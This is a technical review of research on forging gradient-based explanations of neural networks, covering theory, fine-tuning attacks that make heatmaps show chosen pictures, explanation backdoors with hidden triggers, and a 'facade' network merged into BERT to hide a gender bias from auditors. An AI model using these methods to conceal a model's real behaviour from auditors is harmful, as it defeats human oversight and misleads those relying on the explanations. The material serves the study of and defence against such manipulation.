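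A manipulator can do better by making the target very strong, as the bank did with its factor of 1000. If the target is s · h for a large number s, the gradient becomes P∇g + s(I − P)h. Once the map is rescaled for display, the first term becomes negligible as s grows, and the viewer sees only the normal part of h. The original model then no longer affects the map, and the forgery loses only the tangent part of h. For a picture unrelated to the data, that part is again about k/D of its squared length, or 2 to 12 percent for the two MNIST estimates. Losing this much should leave the picture recognizable for most purposes.

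### From a function to a network

The theorem shows that a function G exists, but a manipulator needs a network that computes it. G contains the nearest-point map π, which nobody knows for real images.

When the data are flat, the term to add is a linear function t = n · x − b, where n is a normal vector. Because t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t), two extra hidden units add it exactly to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, two extra units in each layer can pass the values on to the output. The manipulation leaves the original weights unchanged and needs no training.

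For curved data, the available results concern approximation. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in W^{s,p} norms* (2019) restates a theorem by Kurt Hornik about networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation function. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuously differentiable function and its derivatives as closely as desired at every point of a closed, bounded region. The approximation therefore holds on the data manifold too, even though the manifold has no volume. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) extends the result for first derivatives to ReLU networks. So some network has nearly the same outputs as g on the data and nearly the same gradient as G. The original theorem then holds for nearly every input instead of every input, since an input almost exactly on the decision boundary could change class.

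These theorems allow the network to be as large as necessary, but someone manipulating gradients usually starts with a given architecture. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) shows that a network of fixed size can get closer and closer to some functions and their derivatives without ever reaching them, and its weights may grow as it does. In the paper's experiments the weights grew slowly while the error fell fast, but other target functions may require much faster growth.

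Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* that a network of one fixed size can approximate any function with bounded second derivatives, together with its slopes, to any accuracy. The result requires activation functions designed for the purpose, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier with ReLU units.

These results don't show that gradient descent can find a suitable set of weights, even if one exists. For image classifiers, Anders and colleagues therefore train the altered network directly instead of constructing G. They use a loss that rewards both the old outputs and the new explanation, and whether this works has to be tested by experiment.

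### Data with some thickness

Taken literally, the theorem fails for noisy data. If the data fill a layer of any thickness and g̃ equals g throughout it, their gradients are also equal inside it. The gradients can differ there only if the outputs are allowed to differ slightly.

We can estimate how much noise in the data changes the predictions. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) describes a noisy data point as its nearest point on the manifold plus a displacement in a normal direction, which is the same split as in the formula for G. The added term v · (x − π(x)) is therefore zero for clean inputs but generally nonzero for noisy ones. If the displacement is random with standard deviation σ in every normal direction, the change in the output has standard deviation σ‖v‖. For an image with 784 pixels and changes of about 0.5 in each component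 of the gradient, ‖v‖ is about 14, so with σ = 0.01 the score typically shifts by 0.14. Making v ten times as large would shift the score by 1.4, which limits how far a manipulator can go with the large factors of the loan example.

A simple inequality covers normal and tangent directions together. Suppose the outputs of g and g̃ may differ by at most ε at any realistic input, and consider a straight line of length T that stays among realistic inputs. The difference between the two models can change by at most 2ε along this line, so their average slopes along it differ by at most

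2ε / T

In a normal direction, T is the thickness of the data. For ε = 0.01 and a thickness of 0.02, the average slope can change by as much as 1. Tangent directions allow much longer lines, and if T = 10, the average slope can change by at most 0.002. So with noisy data, the two kinds of direction differ only in degree. Small output errors allow a large change in average slope across the manifold but a very small one along it.

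But the inequality limits only averages, and a gradient explanation uses the slope at a single point. Let t be a coordinate along the manifold, and add ε · sin(t/ε) to the output. The output changes by at most ε, but the slope changes by cos(t/ε), which is 1 wherever t/ε is a multiple of 2π. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) does the same to the loss, adding a sine wave with small height ε and high frequency m, which can change each slope by as much as mε. Since m can be arbitrarily large, two models with almost identical losses can have completely different loss gradients.

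Thus even the tangent part of the gradient is fixed only if the outputs agree exactly on the whole manifold. SmoothGrad offers some protection here, because averaging the gradient over noise of size σ multiplies the slope of the sine wave by exp(−σ²/(2ε²)), which is about 1 percent when σ = 3ε. The averaging doesn't remove a steady tilt in a normal direction if the tilt extends farther from the manifold than the noise does.

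### A finite test set

An auditor compares two models on a finite number of inputs, and this requirement is weaker still. Let x₁, …, x_N be all the images in the training and test sets, and let r be less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. Around each image, add the term

χ(‖x − xᵢ‖ / r) · aᵢ · (x − xᵢ), with aᵢ = h − ∇g(xᵢ)

where χ is a smooth function that is 1 near zero and 0 from 1 onward. The term is zero at xᵢ and has the gradient aᵢ there, and it doesn't reach any other image. The new model thus has exactly the same outputs on all N images and shows exactly the target map on each, including its tangent part. The remaining error isn't k/D but zero. The construction doesn't use a manifold at all.

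*The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026) uses a theorem that does the same with an actual network. For suitable smooth activation functions, a network with one hidden layer can match any prescribed values and derivatives at any finite set of points. The construction needs too many hidden units to be practical for images. To match first derivatives at N points with D-dimensional inputs, it uses as many units as there are ways to choose D items from (D + 1)N, which is around 10⁴⁷¹ for two MNIST images. Much smaller networks may well suffice, but the theorem doesn't provide them.

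The isolated terms leave the model's gradient unchanged on new images outside all the little balls. A manipulator can therefore forge the auditor's explanations completely only if they know which images the auditor will use. Otherwise, they need a change that also applies to unseen images. The extension theorem provides one, though with the tangent error.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about changing predictions instead of gradients. It covers models of the form f(x) = ψ(w · φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of features that the model has learned, such as the activations of the last hidden layer or the leaves that x reaches in a set of decision trees, and ψ is an increasing function such as the sigmoid. One can change the prediction for any single data point to any value that ψ can take, while keeping all the others, if and only if the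 points' feature vectors are linearly independent. Points with identical features count as one, and their predictions change together.

The proof resembles the loan example, where the bank added a weight vector perpendicular to all the data, so no score changed. Chou and colleagues take the part of φ(x) that is perpendicular to the feature vectors of all the other points. Adding a multiple of it to w changes the score of x without changing the others. Such perpendicular directions exist in the loan example because the data fill too few dimensions, and here because there are too few data points for the number of features.

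The argument extends to gradients, although the theorem doesn't mention them. The slope of the raw score with respect to pixel j is w · ∂φ/∂xⱼ, which is linear in w, like the score. Fixing the N outputs and all D components of the gradient at one point gives N + D linear equations for w. These have a solution for any target values if the N feature vectors and the D derivative vectors ∂φ/∂xⱼ at that point are all linearly independent. For the 70,000 images of MNIST, this requires at least 70,784 features, and prescribing the gradient at every image requires about 55 million.

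Chou and colleagues call their condition mild because it only requires a large enough model. That description is reasonable for the boosted decision trees in their experiments, but not for changes to the last layer of a typical image classifier. The MNIST network of Anders and colleagues, for example, has 500 units in its last hidden layer, far fewer than the number of images. Manipulating such a network requires changing the earlier layers too, which makes the problem nonlinear.

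The experiments on tabular data show that a good test score does little to constrain a single prediction. Chou and colleagues used four standard datasets and required the altered model to stay within 1 percent of the reference model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities. By editing the trees for one person at a time, they could reverse the decision for all but one person in the validation sets. They also tried a subtler method that required no editing, in which they trained thousands of models with different settings and selected one that gave the desired answer.

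| Dataset | Edited model: people whose probability can move to 0.9 or 0.1 on the other side of the cutoff | Selected model: people whose decision can be reversed | The same, if the model must also pass other accuracy and fairness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (repayment of home-equity credit) | 99.9% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS (re-arrest within two years) | 91% | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 99.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
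| German credit | 30% | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The edited models do worst on German credit because its validation set has only 200 people, so one extreme prediction affects the Brier score more. According to Chou and colleagues, an auditor who can only query the model would miss both methods. Access to the training data and code would expose an edited model but not a selected one, because the disclosed procedure does produce the selected model.

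Retraining a model repeatedly and selecting a version with the desired explanation could also work, at least with few features. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, retrained networks with different random seeds or with one training example removed. On the German Credit dataset, models of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of their five most important features. A bank could keep retraining until gender dropped out of the top five. But this method couldn't make an image model's gradient look like a chosen picture, because the gradient components normal to the data manifold are random and would hardly ever resemble it.

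### When only the labels or the probabilities have to match

If only the predicted labels have to stay the same, rather than the scores, we don't need a manifold or a finite test set. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-class model and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function u, even one unrelated to the model, there is another model that gives the same label at every possible input and has the gradient of u everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin region around the decision boundary. The new model's score is u plus a constant in each region, chosen to make the score positive where the old label was positive and negative where it was negative. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient.

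For the loan model, let u be the income. The new score is income + 1 on the men's side of the boundary and income − 2 on the women's side. The bank still lends to all men and no women, but for every applicant the gradient is nonzero only for income. The scores differ from the original model's, so an auditor who sees the predicted probabilities could tell the two models apart.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out another way to change input gradients, which works in any classifier with a softmax. Adding the same function of the input to every class's score changes each score's input gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged at all inputs, on or off the data manifold.

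## Fine-tuning an image classifier to show a chosen saliency map

To alter an image classifier, Anders and colleagues train a copy of it a little further:

1. Copy the trained model g. The copy g̃ starts with the same weights, and only the copy's weights will change.
2. Choose a target map hᵗ, such as a drawing with as many pixels as the images.
3. For a batch of training images xᵢ, compute the outputs of both models and the copy's explanations h̃(xᵢ).
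4. Adjust the copy's weights slightly to reduce the loss below, and repeat with new batches until the loss stops falling.

Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − g̃(xᵢ)‖² + γ · Σᵢ ‖h̃(xᵢ) − hᵗ‖²

The first sum keeps the outputs close to the original model's, the second moves the explanations toward the target, and γ sets the balance between them. The manipulator doesn't need labels, because the original model supplies the outputs to imitate. Dombrowski and colleagues used a similar loss to alter a single image instead of the network.

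### Second derivatives and ReLU networks

Reducing the second sum during training requires computing how the input gradient changes with each weight. The input gradient is already a derivative, so this is a second derivative, ∂²g̃/∂θ∂x, taken once with respect to the input x and once with respect to a weight θ. Software computes it by backpropagating twice. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the forward pass and the backward pass that produces the input gradient as a single network of twice the depth, then backpropagates through that network as usual.

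Adding a loss term on the input gradient moderately increases the computation needed for training. Most of the computing time goes into multiplying by weight matrices or applying convolutions. By Etmann's count, ordinary training of a network with L layers takes 2L − 1 such operations per step, and the added term usually raises this to 5L − 2. For ReLU networks with the score taken before the softmax, the total is 4L − 1, about twice as many as in ordinary training.

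Fine-tuning can reshape the input gradient of a ReLU network without replacing the ReLU. Take a single hidden unit, g̃ = u · max(0, w · x + b). While the unit is active, its input gradient is uw, which changes with a small change in u or w but not in x. Dombrowski and colleagues had to replace the ReLU during their search because they needed second derivatives with respect to the input alone, and those vanish for a ReLU.

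The bias b does not appear in uw, and Etmann shows that in ReLU networks the explanation term has zero derivative with respect to every bias, again with the score taken before the softmax. Yet biases affect the explanation because they determine where each unit switches on. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model is max(0, x − b), and the target slope is 0. The slope is 1 for inputs above b and 0 for inputs below it, so the mean squared error is 1 − b. A larger b would reduce this error, but the derivative with respect to b is zero at each individual input, so training on the explanation term never changes b.

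Etmann notes that averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps when units switch on or off. In the example, the average is a smooth function of b, but the computed derivative still doesn't equal its slope. Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, encountered this error in a physics problem whose loss contains the slope of a network with 50 ReLU units. PyTorch omitted the contribution of the jumps, and training settled on a wrong solution even when it started from the right one. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, fixed the error.

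The manipulation loss involves the same kind of second derivative, although Rowan didn't study explanations. On a ReLU network, fine-tuning therefore follows an incomplete gradient and may not reach the best forgery the network could produce. The experiments below still succeeded on ReLU networks.

### Moving the heatmaps of ImageNet classifiers

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) introduced the idea of fine-tuning a model to change its explanations. They used VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, all pretrained on ImageNet. Their loss also has two terms, but the first is the ordinary classification loss on the labels, which keeps the model accurate without requiring each output to stay the same.

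Most of the heatmaps that Heo and colleagues manipulated aren't input gradients. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map's entries, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Heo and colleagues also manipulated LRP, but usually stopped it at a late layer too, because that version was easier to manipulate than LRP at the pixels.

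They tried four kinds of fooling:

- Location fooling uses a target map that is bright in a frame along the image's edge and dark in the middle.
- Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original model's map.
- Center-mass fooling moves the map's center of mass as far as possible from its original position.
- Active fooling swaps the maps of two classes. Heo and colleagues made collages of elephants and fire trucks and trained the model to highlight the truck when asked about the elephant, and vice versa.

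An image counts as fooled if its score on the relevant measure falls within a range that the researchers chose by looking at example maps. For location fooling, the map's mean squared distance from the frame must be at most 0.2. A blank map would not count, because the frame covers 49 percent of the map and the distance would be 0.49. The table gives the share of images fooled when the researchers tested the same saliency method they had manipulated. They used 10,000 ImageNet validation images for the first three kinds of fooling and 200 new collages for active fooling.

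| Fooling | Manipulated method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Center-mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Active (elephant / truck) | LRP | 94.5% / 95.0% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 0% / 0% |
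| Active (elephant / truck) | Grad-CAM | 1.0% / 70.0% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 4.0% / 0% |

Making a map uninformative was easier than making it point at the wrong object, which Heo and colleagues call active fooling. Active fooling almost never met their threshold for success on DenseNet121, but they suspect the threshold was too strict because some maps looked partly swapped.

The manipulated models had slightly lower top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. It fell from 72.4 percent to between 70.4 and 72.1 for VGG19, from 76.1 to between 73.0 and 75.9 for ResNet50, and from 74.4 to between 71.7 and 73.7 for DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues describe the loss as around 2 percent, but the largest drop is 3.1 percentage points. An auditor without the original model would have little reason to be suspicious. Still, these models don't meet the extension theorem's requirement that they agree with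 the originals on all the data.

The effect carried over unevenly to other explanation methods. When the researchers moved ResNet50's LRP maps to the frame, 42 percent of its Grad-CAM maps also counted as fooled, compared with under 1 percent for VGG19. When they used location fooling on Grad-CAM instead, at most 6 percent of the LRP maps counted as fooled on any of the three networks. An auditor who compares several methods might therefore notice that they disagree, but methods often disagree about models that haven't been manipulated too.

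SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues applied location fooling to the plain gradient of VGG19, and by the time the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong, the model had lost around 10 percent of its top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the correct class among the five highest scores). The other manipulations lowered top-5 accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports a different result on a variant of MNIST. Its training loss favored input gradients concentrated in a patch in the top left corner. Accuracy was the same as with the classification loss alone, but the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became entirely uninterpretable. The simpler images may explain part of the difference, and making a map uninterpretable is also easier than making it show a bright frame. The amount of noise SmoothGrad adds matters as well.

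Heo and colleagues also applied location fooling to the Grad-CAM heatmaps of an adversarially trained ResNet50, continuing the adversarial training as they did so. The heatmaps moved to the frame, while accuracy held steady on both clean and attacked images. Adversarial training limits how much the output can change near an image, including in directions normal to the data manifold. That limit applies to changes in the pixels, whereas Grad-CAM uses derivatives with respect to late activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the input gradients of such a model are as easy to change.

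The same caution applies to most of the ImageNet results. Real images may also produce activations that fill only a small part of the space of possible activations. That would explain why the late-layer maps are so easy to change, but Heo and colleagues didn't test this. Their simplest example, on the Adult income dataset, is closer to the loan model. Location fooling removed race and sex from a small network's LRP explanation with essentially no change in accuracy.

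### A "42" in every saliency map

Anders and colleagues tried to make the explanation of every image show the same unrelated picture, a drawing of the number 42, while keeping the class probabilities nearly unchanged. For MNIST and FashionMNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), they used a small convolutional network with four layers, and for CIFAR-10 they used a VGG16. They fine-tuned a copy of each classifier using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 4.

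The resulting maps scored about 0.8 against the drawing on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. This score was for the FashionMNIST test set, which was not used in the fine-tuning. The network had therefore learned a change that extends to new images, as in the extension theorem, and not just a separate correction around each training image, like the isolated terms that can forge the gradient on a finite test set.

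The heatmaps don't show the signs of the derivatives, which the theorem takes into account. For display, Anders and colleagues take absolute values, add up the color channels and rescale the total to 1. Losing the signs helps the manipulator. In the example of two pixels that are always equally bright, the vector (1, 1) is tangent to the data, so adding it to the gradient changes the predictions. The manipulator can instead add (1, −1), which is normal to the data and has the same absolute values. A manipulator can therefore sometimes match a target's heatmap even when the target lies entirely along the data.

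Their table of test accuracies, in percent, has one row for the original model and one for each manipulated explanation method:

| Model | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Gradient manipulated | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Input × gradient manipulated | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated Gradients manipulated | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP manipulated | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

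The accuracy change given in the paper's text, about 0.2 percent, fits the two grayscale sets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by between 0.39 and 0.94 points. In the worst case, the error rate rises from 7.53 to 8.47 percent, so the manipulated model makes about an eighth more mistakes. The explanation term must cause nearly all of this drop, because the copy starts with exactly the original outputs and training on the first term alone would not change them.

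The text also understates the change in the outputs on CIFAR-10. It gives the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities as around 10⁻³, but the paper's table lists 0.0065 to 0.0093 for CIFAR-10, about 0.0012 for MNIST and at most 0.00015 for FashionMNIST. However, 4 of the 12 Kullback–Leibler divergences in another table match these squared differences after rounding. The divergence is a different measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and one of the tables probably contains errors.

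The paper is also inconsistent about how many manipulated models there were. According to the text, the same one was used for the gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients, which would show that the manipulation carries over from one method to another. But the table gives three different accuracies on every dataset, and a single model would have only one. The text may refer only to the example images, with separate models used for the tables.

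A single model could plausibly fool at least the first two methods. After the normalization that Anders and colleagues applied, black pixels have a constant nonzero value, so multiplying the gradient by the image leaves a "42" visible wherever the background is black. But if the measurements come from a separate model for each method, they don't show that a model manipulated to fool one method would also fool an auditor who uses another.

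### How much of the change is normal to the manifold?

Any change that brings the explanation closer to the target lowers the explanation term of the loss, whether the change is tangent or normal to the data manifold. The output term should penalize tangent changes indirectly, because they affect the outputs on other training images. With γ = 4, however, fine-tuning may still increase the output error to produce a better "42", and the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it did.

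Anders and colleagues estimated the data manifold's tangent space at each image and removed the component normal to it from the explanations of the original and manipulated models. The projected maps looked similar for both models, and the researchers conclude that the manipulation mainly changed the normal component.

The conclusion that the change is mainly normal to the data manifold is probably right, but the same would be true of almost any change. The FashionMNIST experiment used a tangent space of k = 30 dimensions in an input space of D = 784 dimensions. A change in a random direction would have about 4 percent of its squared length in the tangent space and 96 percent outside it. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning avoided the tangent directions.

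Similar-looking projected maps are somewhat better evidence, though not conclusive. In the digit classifier of Bordt and colleagues, the tangent part had 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. A random change as long as the gradient would therefore alter the projected map by roughly a third of the map's length, so the old pattern might still be recognizable. Errors in the estimated tangent space add further uncertainty.

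A more direct test would compute

‖P(∇g̃ − ∇g)‖² / ‖∇g̃ − ∇g‖²

and compare it with k/D. A value well below k/D would mean that fine-tuning had left the tangent part alone to a greater extent than chance would explain. Generated images are best suited to this test, because their tangent space is known. Anders and colleagues compare whole maps instead, using measures such as SSIM and correlation. They also tried to manipulate the projected maps directly and had much less success, which fits the idea that the outputs hold the tangent part in place.

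### Hidden triggers and more realistic heatmaps

Later researchers used the same two-term loss to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) trains a network whose saliency map highlights the image border only if the image contains the attacker's trigger. Someone who downloads the model and validates it on ordinary images won't see the false maps.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a trigger to control both the prediction and the explanation. In one version, the trigger changes the predicted class and moves the heatmap to an irrelevant region, which distracts an analyst from the trigger. In another, the class changes but the heatmap stays the same, so the explanation gives no sign of an attack. One model can have several triggers, each with its own target heatmap. These models' predictions do change, but only on inputs with a trigger,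 which ordinary test data don't contain.

The false maps of Heo and colleagues might also be detectable because they look unusual. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tried to make false maps statistically inconspicuous by matching their entropy to that of real ones. A heatmap's entropy is high if the brightness is spread over many cells and low if it is concentrated in a few. Earlier work had found an average entropy of 3.35 in some models trained to focus on regions marked by people. Piland and colleagues designed a false map with nearly the same value. It has 28 equally bright cells around the edge of a 7 × 7 grid and a dark center, which gives an entropy of ln 28 ≈ 3.33.

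They first trained networks to tell photographs of real, healthy irises from six other kinds of image, such as printouts, textured contact lenses and artificial eyes. Networks trained with the false map averaged 0.977 over five runs, compared with 0.972 for networks trained with regions that people had marked as important. These values are labeled AUROC in the table's caption and accuracy in its column heading, but on either measure the networks trained with the false map did no worse than those trained with the human-marked regions. The comparison does not include a network trained without any target map.

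On ImageNet, Piland and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained convolutional networks for one epoch each, which took only about five hours per network on a single graphics card. They then measured how much the heatmaps of 5,000 validation images had changed, and tested a defense of their own.

The defense, DiffGradCAM, replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with the difference between that score and an aggregate of the other classes' scores. In the main version, the aggregate is their mean. Subtracting the mean cancels any function added equally to every score, which is the kind of change Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out. The table shows the mean squared change in the heatmaps after fine-tuning, with every map scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant of Grad-CAM that gives each cell of a feature map its own weight.

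| Heatmap method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM (mean) | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ (mean) | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Subtracting the mean made Grad-CAM far more stable on three of the four networks but didn't help on ConvNeXt, the newest. Grad-CAM++ was already about as stable without the subtraction.

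The fine-tuning targeted ordinary class activation maps, but a manipulator who knew about the defense could put DiffGradCAM into the loss. Subtracting the scores cancels only a function added to all of them. A manipulator can still add a function that is zero on the data to one score and not to the others. With two classes, the difference between the scores is a single function, so the extension theorem applies to its input gradient.

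The experiments above that altered the model all used convolutional networks for images and a small network for the tabular Adult data. *eXIAA* (2025) changes the saliency maps and Integrated Gradients of a more recent architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B16, but it does so by altering the image. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted changes to the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without changing its predictions. It describes the security of explanations in vision-language models as largely unexplored.

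The two-term loss would work for a vision transformer without modification. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the gradient has no jumps that automatic differentiation would miss. We can't infer from the results on convolutional networks how closely a large transformer could reproduce a chosen picture or how much accuracy it would lose, since those results already vary widely between architectures.

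## Altered gradients in language models, feature visualizations and perturbation methods

Fine-tuning a model to show a false explanation works less well on text. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, report that it noticeably lowered the accuracy of language models in preliminary experiments. They instead left the original model g unchanged and added the scores of a second, smaller network s, which they call a facade:

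g̃(x) = g(x) + s(x)

On real text, the facade gives all classes nearly the same score, so g determines the prediction. But the facade's scores change steeply with the input, so its gradient can dominate the gradient of the sum.

### A facade network for text

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Wang and colleagues take the gradient with respect to these numbers and give token i the attribution

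aᵢ = |∇ᵢL · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, ∇ᵢL is the part of the gradient that belongs to it, and L is the loss for the class that the model predicts. This is input × gradient added up over one token's numbers, except that it uses the loss instead of the score before the softmax. A function added equally to every class's score cancels in this loss, so the facade has to give the differences between the scores a steep slope.

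The researchers train the facade separately from g, by minimizing

−1000 · Σ_{j∈A} aⱼ − H(s(x))

The first term rewards attribution on a chosen set A of tokens, which contains only the first token of the text in one version and the stop words, such as "the" and "of", in the other. H is the entropy of the facade's class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. As written, the loss rewards the chosen tokens' share of the attribution, not the length of the gradient, so it doesn't guarantee that the facade's gradient will outweigh g's. In some experiments, the researchers also fine-tuned g to have smaller gradients.

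An auditor could easily spot a sum of two separate networks, so Wang and colleagues join them layer by layer:

1. A token's embedding in the merged model is g's embedding followed by the facade's.
2. Each merged weight matrix has g's matrix in the upper left, the facade's in the lower right and zeros elsewhere, so neither network affects the other.
3. The facade's attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, run alongside those of g.
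4. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations, treats the two parts separately.
5. The last step adds the two sets of scores.

The original model, BERT-base, uses 768 numbers per token, and the facade uses 256. The merged network therefore uses 1,024, the same as the larger published model BERT-large, so BERT-large's code can load and run it. Shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros makes the blocks harder to see, and didn't affect the output in preliminary experiments.

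The merged embedding works like the taxes column in the loan example. The first 768 numbers already identify the token, and the token determines the 256 new numbers, so the new numbers add no information. But they add input components, and the facade's entire gradient lies along them.

The table shows the percentage of validation examples in which a first token or a stop word received the highest attribution, before and after the merger. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

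| Task | Target of the facade | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | First token | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Sentiment | Stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference | First token | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Inference | Stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering | First token | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
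| Question answering | Stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |

Accuracy on sentiment and inference changed by at most half a percentage point, and the merged models gave the same predictions as the originals in 99 and 98 percent of cases, respectively. Question answering was harder to manipulate. The stop-word facade reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0 to 73.4 percent. The first-token facade did not reduce this share, but it raised the first token's average share of the attribution only from 1 to 11 percent. On its own, that facade gave the first token 95 percent of the attribution, so g's gradient must have outweighed the facade's in the merged model. The loss does nothing to prevent this.

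SmoothGrad gave almost no protection, although Heo and colleagues had found it hard to manipulate on an image classifier. The facade's slope apparently extends farther from the text than the noise SmoothGrad adds.

The facade affected Integrated Gradients much less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, which means that two models with the same outputs on all inputs get the same explanation. But the plain gradient also has this property, according to Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods, and the facade still manipulated it. A likelier reason is that Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, here a text whose embeddings are all zero. If the facade's output is nearly the same for both, its contributions add up to nearly zero. A large contribution to one token would then need an opposite one elsewhere,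 yet the first-token facades on their own put at least 94 percent of the Integrated Gradients attribution on the first token. Their total contribution must therefore be small, though it can still dominate if g contributes even less. After the researchers reduced g's gradients, the first token received the highest attribution in 48 percent of the sentiment examples but only 6 percent of the inference examples.

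Two other methods use gradients to choose which tokens to edit. One of them, input reduction, repeatedly removes the token with the lowest attribution as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining tokens are supposed to matter most. Merging the model with the stop-word facade increased the share of examples reduced to only stop words from 5 to 28 percent for sentiment and from 3 to 34 percent for inference. This almost never happened in question answering.

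HotFlip, a method for constructing adversarial examples, repeatedly replaces the token with the largest gradient until the prediction changes. In the original sentiment model, one replacement was enough for 31.7 percent of the reviews. With the first-token facade, 31.4 percent needed two, because HotFlip usually began by replacing the first token, which had no effect on the prediction. The stop-word facade hindered HotFlip more, raising the average to 6.6 replacements for sentiment and 5.5 for inference when combined with a version of g that had smaller gradients.

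Wang and colleagues also hid a gender bias. They trained a model to distinguish surgeons' biographies from physicians', after removing nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender would predict the profession. They then merged it with the facade already trained for sentiment. Before the merger, gender pronouns received 15 percent more attribution than the average token, and afterwards 56 percent less. Accuracy on the 313 validation biographies fell from 95.85 to 95.53 percent, or one more mistake. Integrated Gradients still gave the pronouns 54 percent more attribution than the average token in the merged model.

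### What "off the manifold" means for text

Points between two word embeddings don't correspond to any word, so real texts are isolated points in embedding space. In the notation used for images, k = 0, so there are no tangent directions, P is zero, and the whole gradient is normal.

Gradients are easier to forge for language models than for image models. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can read only finitely many texts, including nonsensical ones, so the isolated corrections that can forge the gradient on a finite test set work for every possible input. The manipulator therefore doesn't need to know which texts the auditor will use. Two different texts of the same length differ in at least one token, so they are at least as far apart as the two closest token embeddings, which leaves room for a separate correction around each.

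The number of possible texts is enormous, so this proves only that such a function exists. The facade is an approximation of that function that a small network can learn from examples.

A language model's outputs at two tokens fix only the average slope on the line between their embeddings, so the slope at either end can be anything. The gradient at a token is still informative in an unaltered model because the slope usually changes gradually enough to give a rough idea of how another token would change the output. HotFlip relies on this, and its success with single replacements shows that the approximation is often good enough. With a facade, the slope at the first token predicts a large change, but the output bends back before the second token.

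We could also treat the word embeddings as an approximate surface and the directions toward similar words as tangent to it. The tangent part of the gradient would then describe how the output changes when we replace a word with a similar one. But that part would depend on how many neighbors we include, and the outputs at those neighbors would still determine only the average slopes between words.

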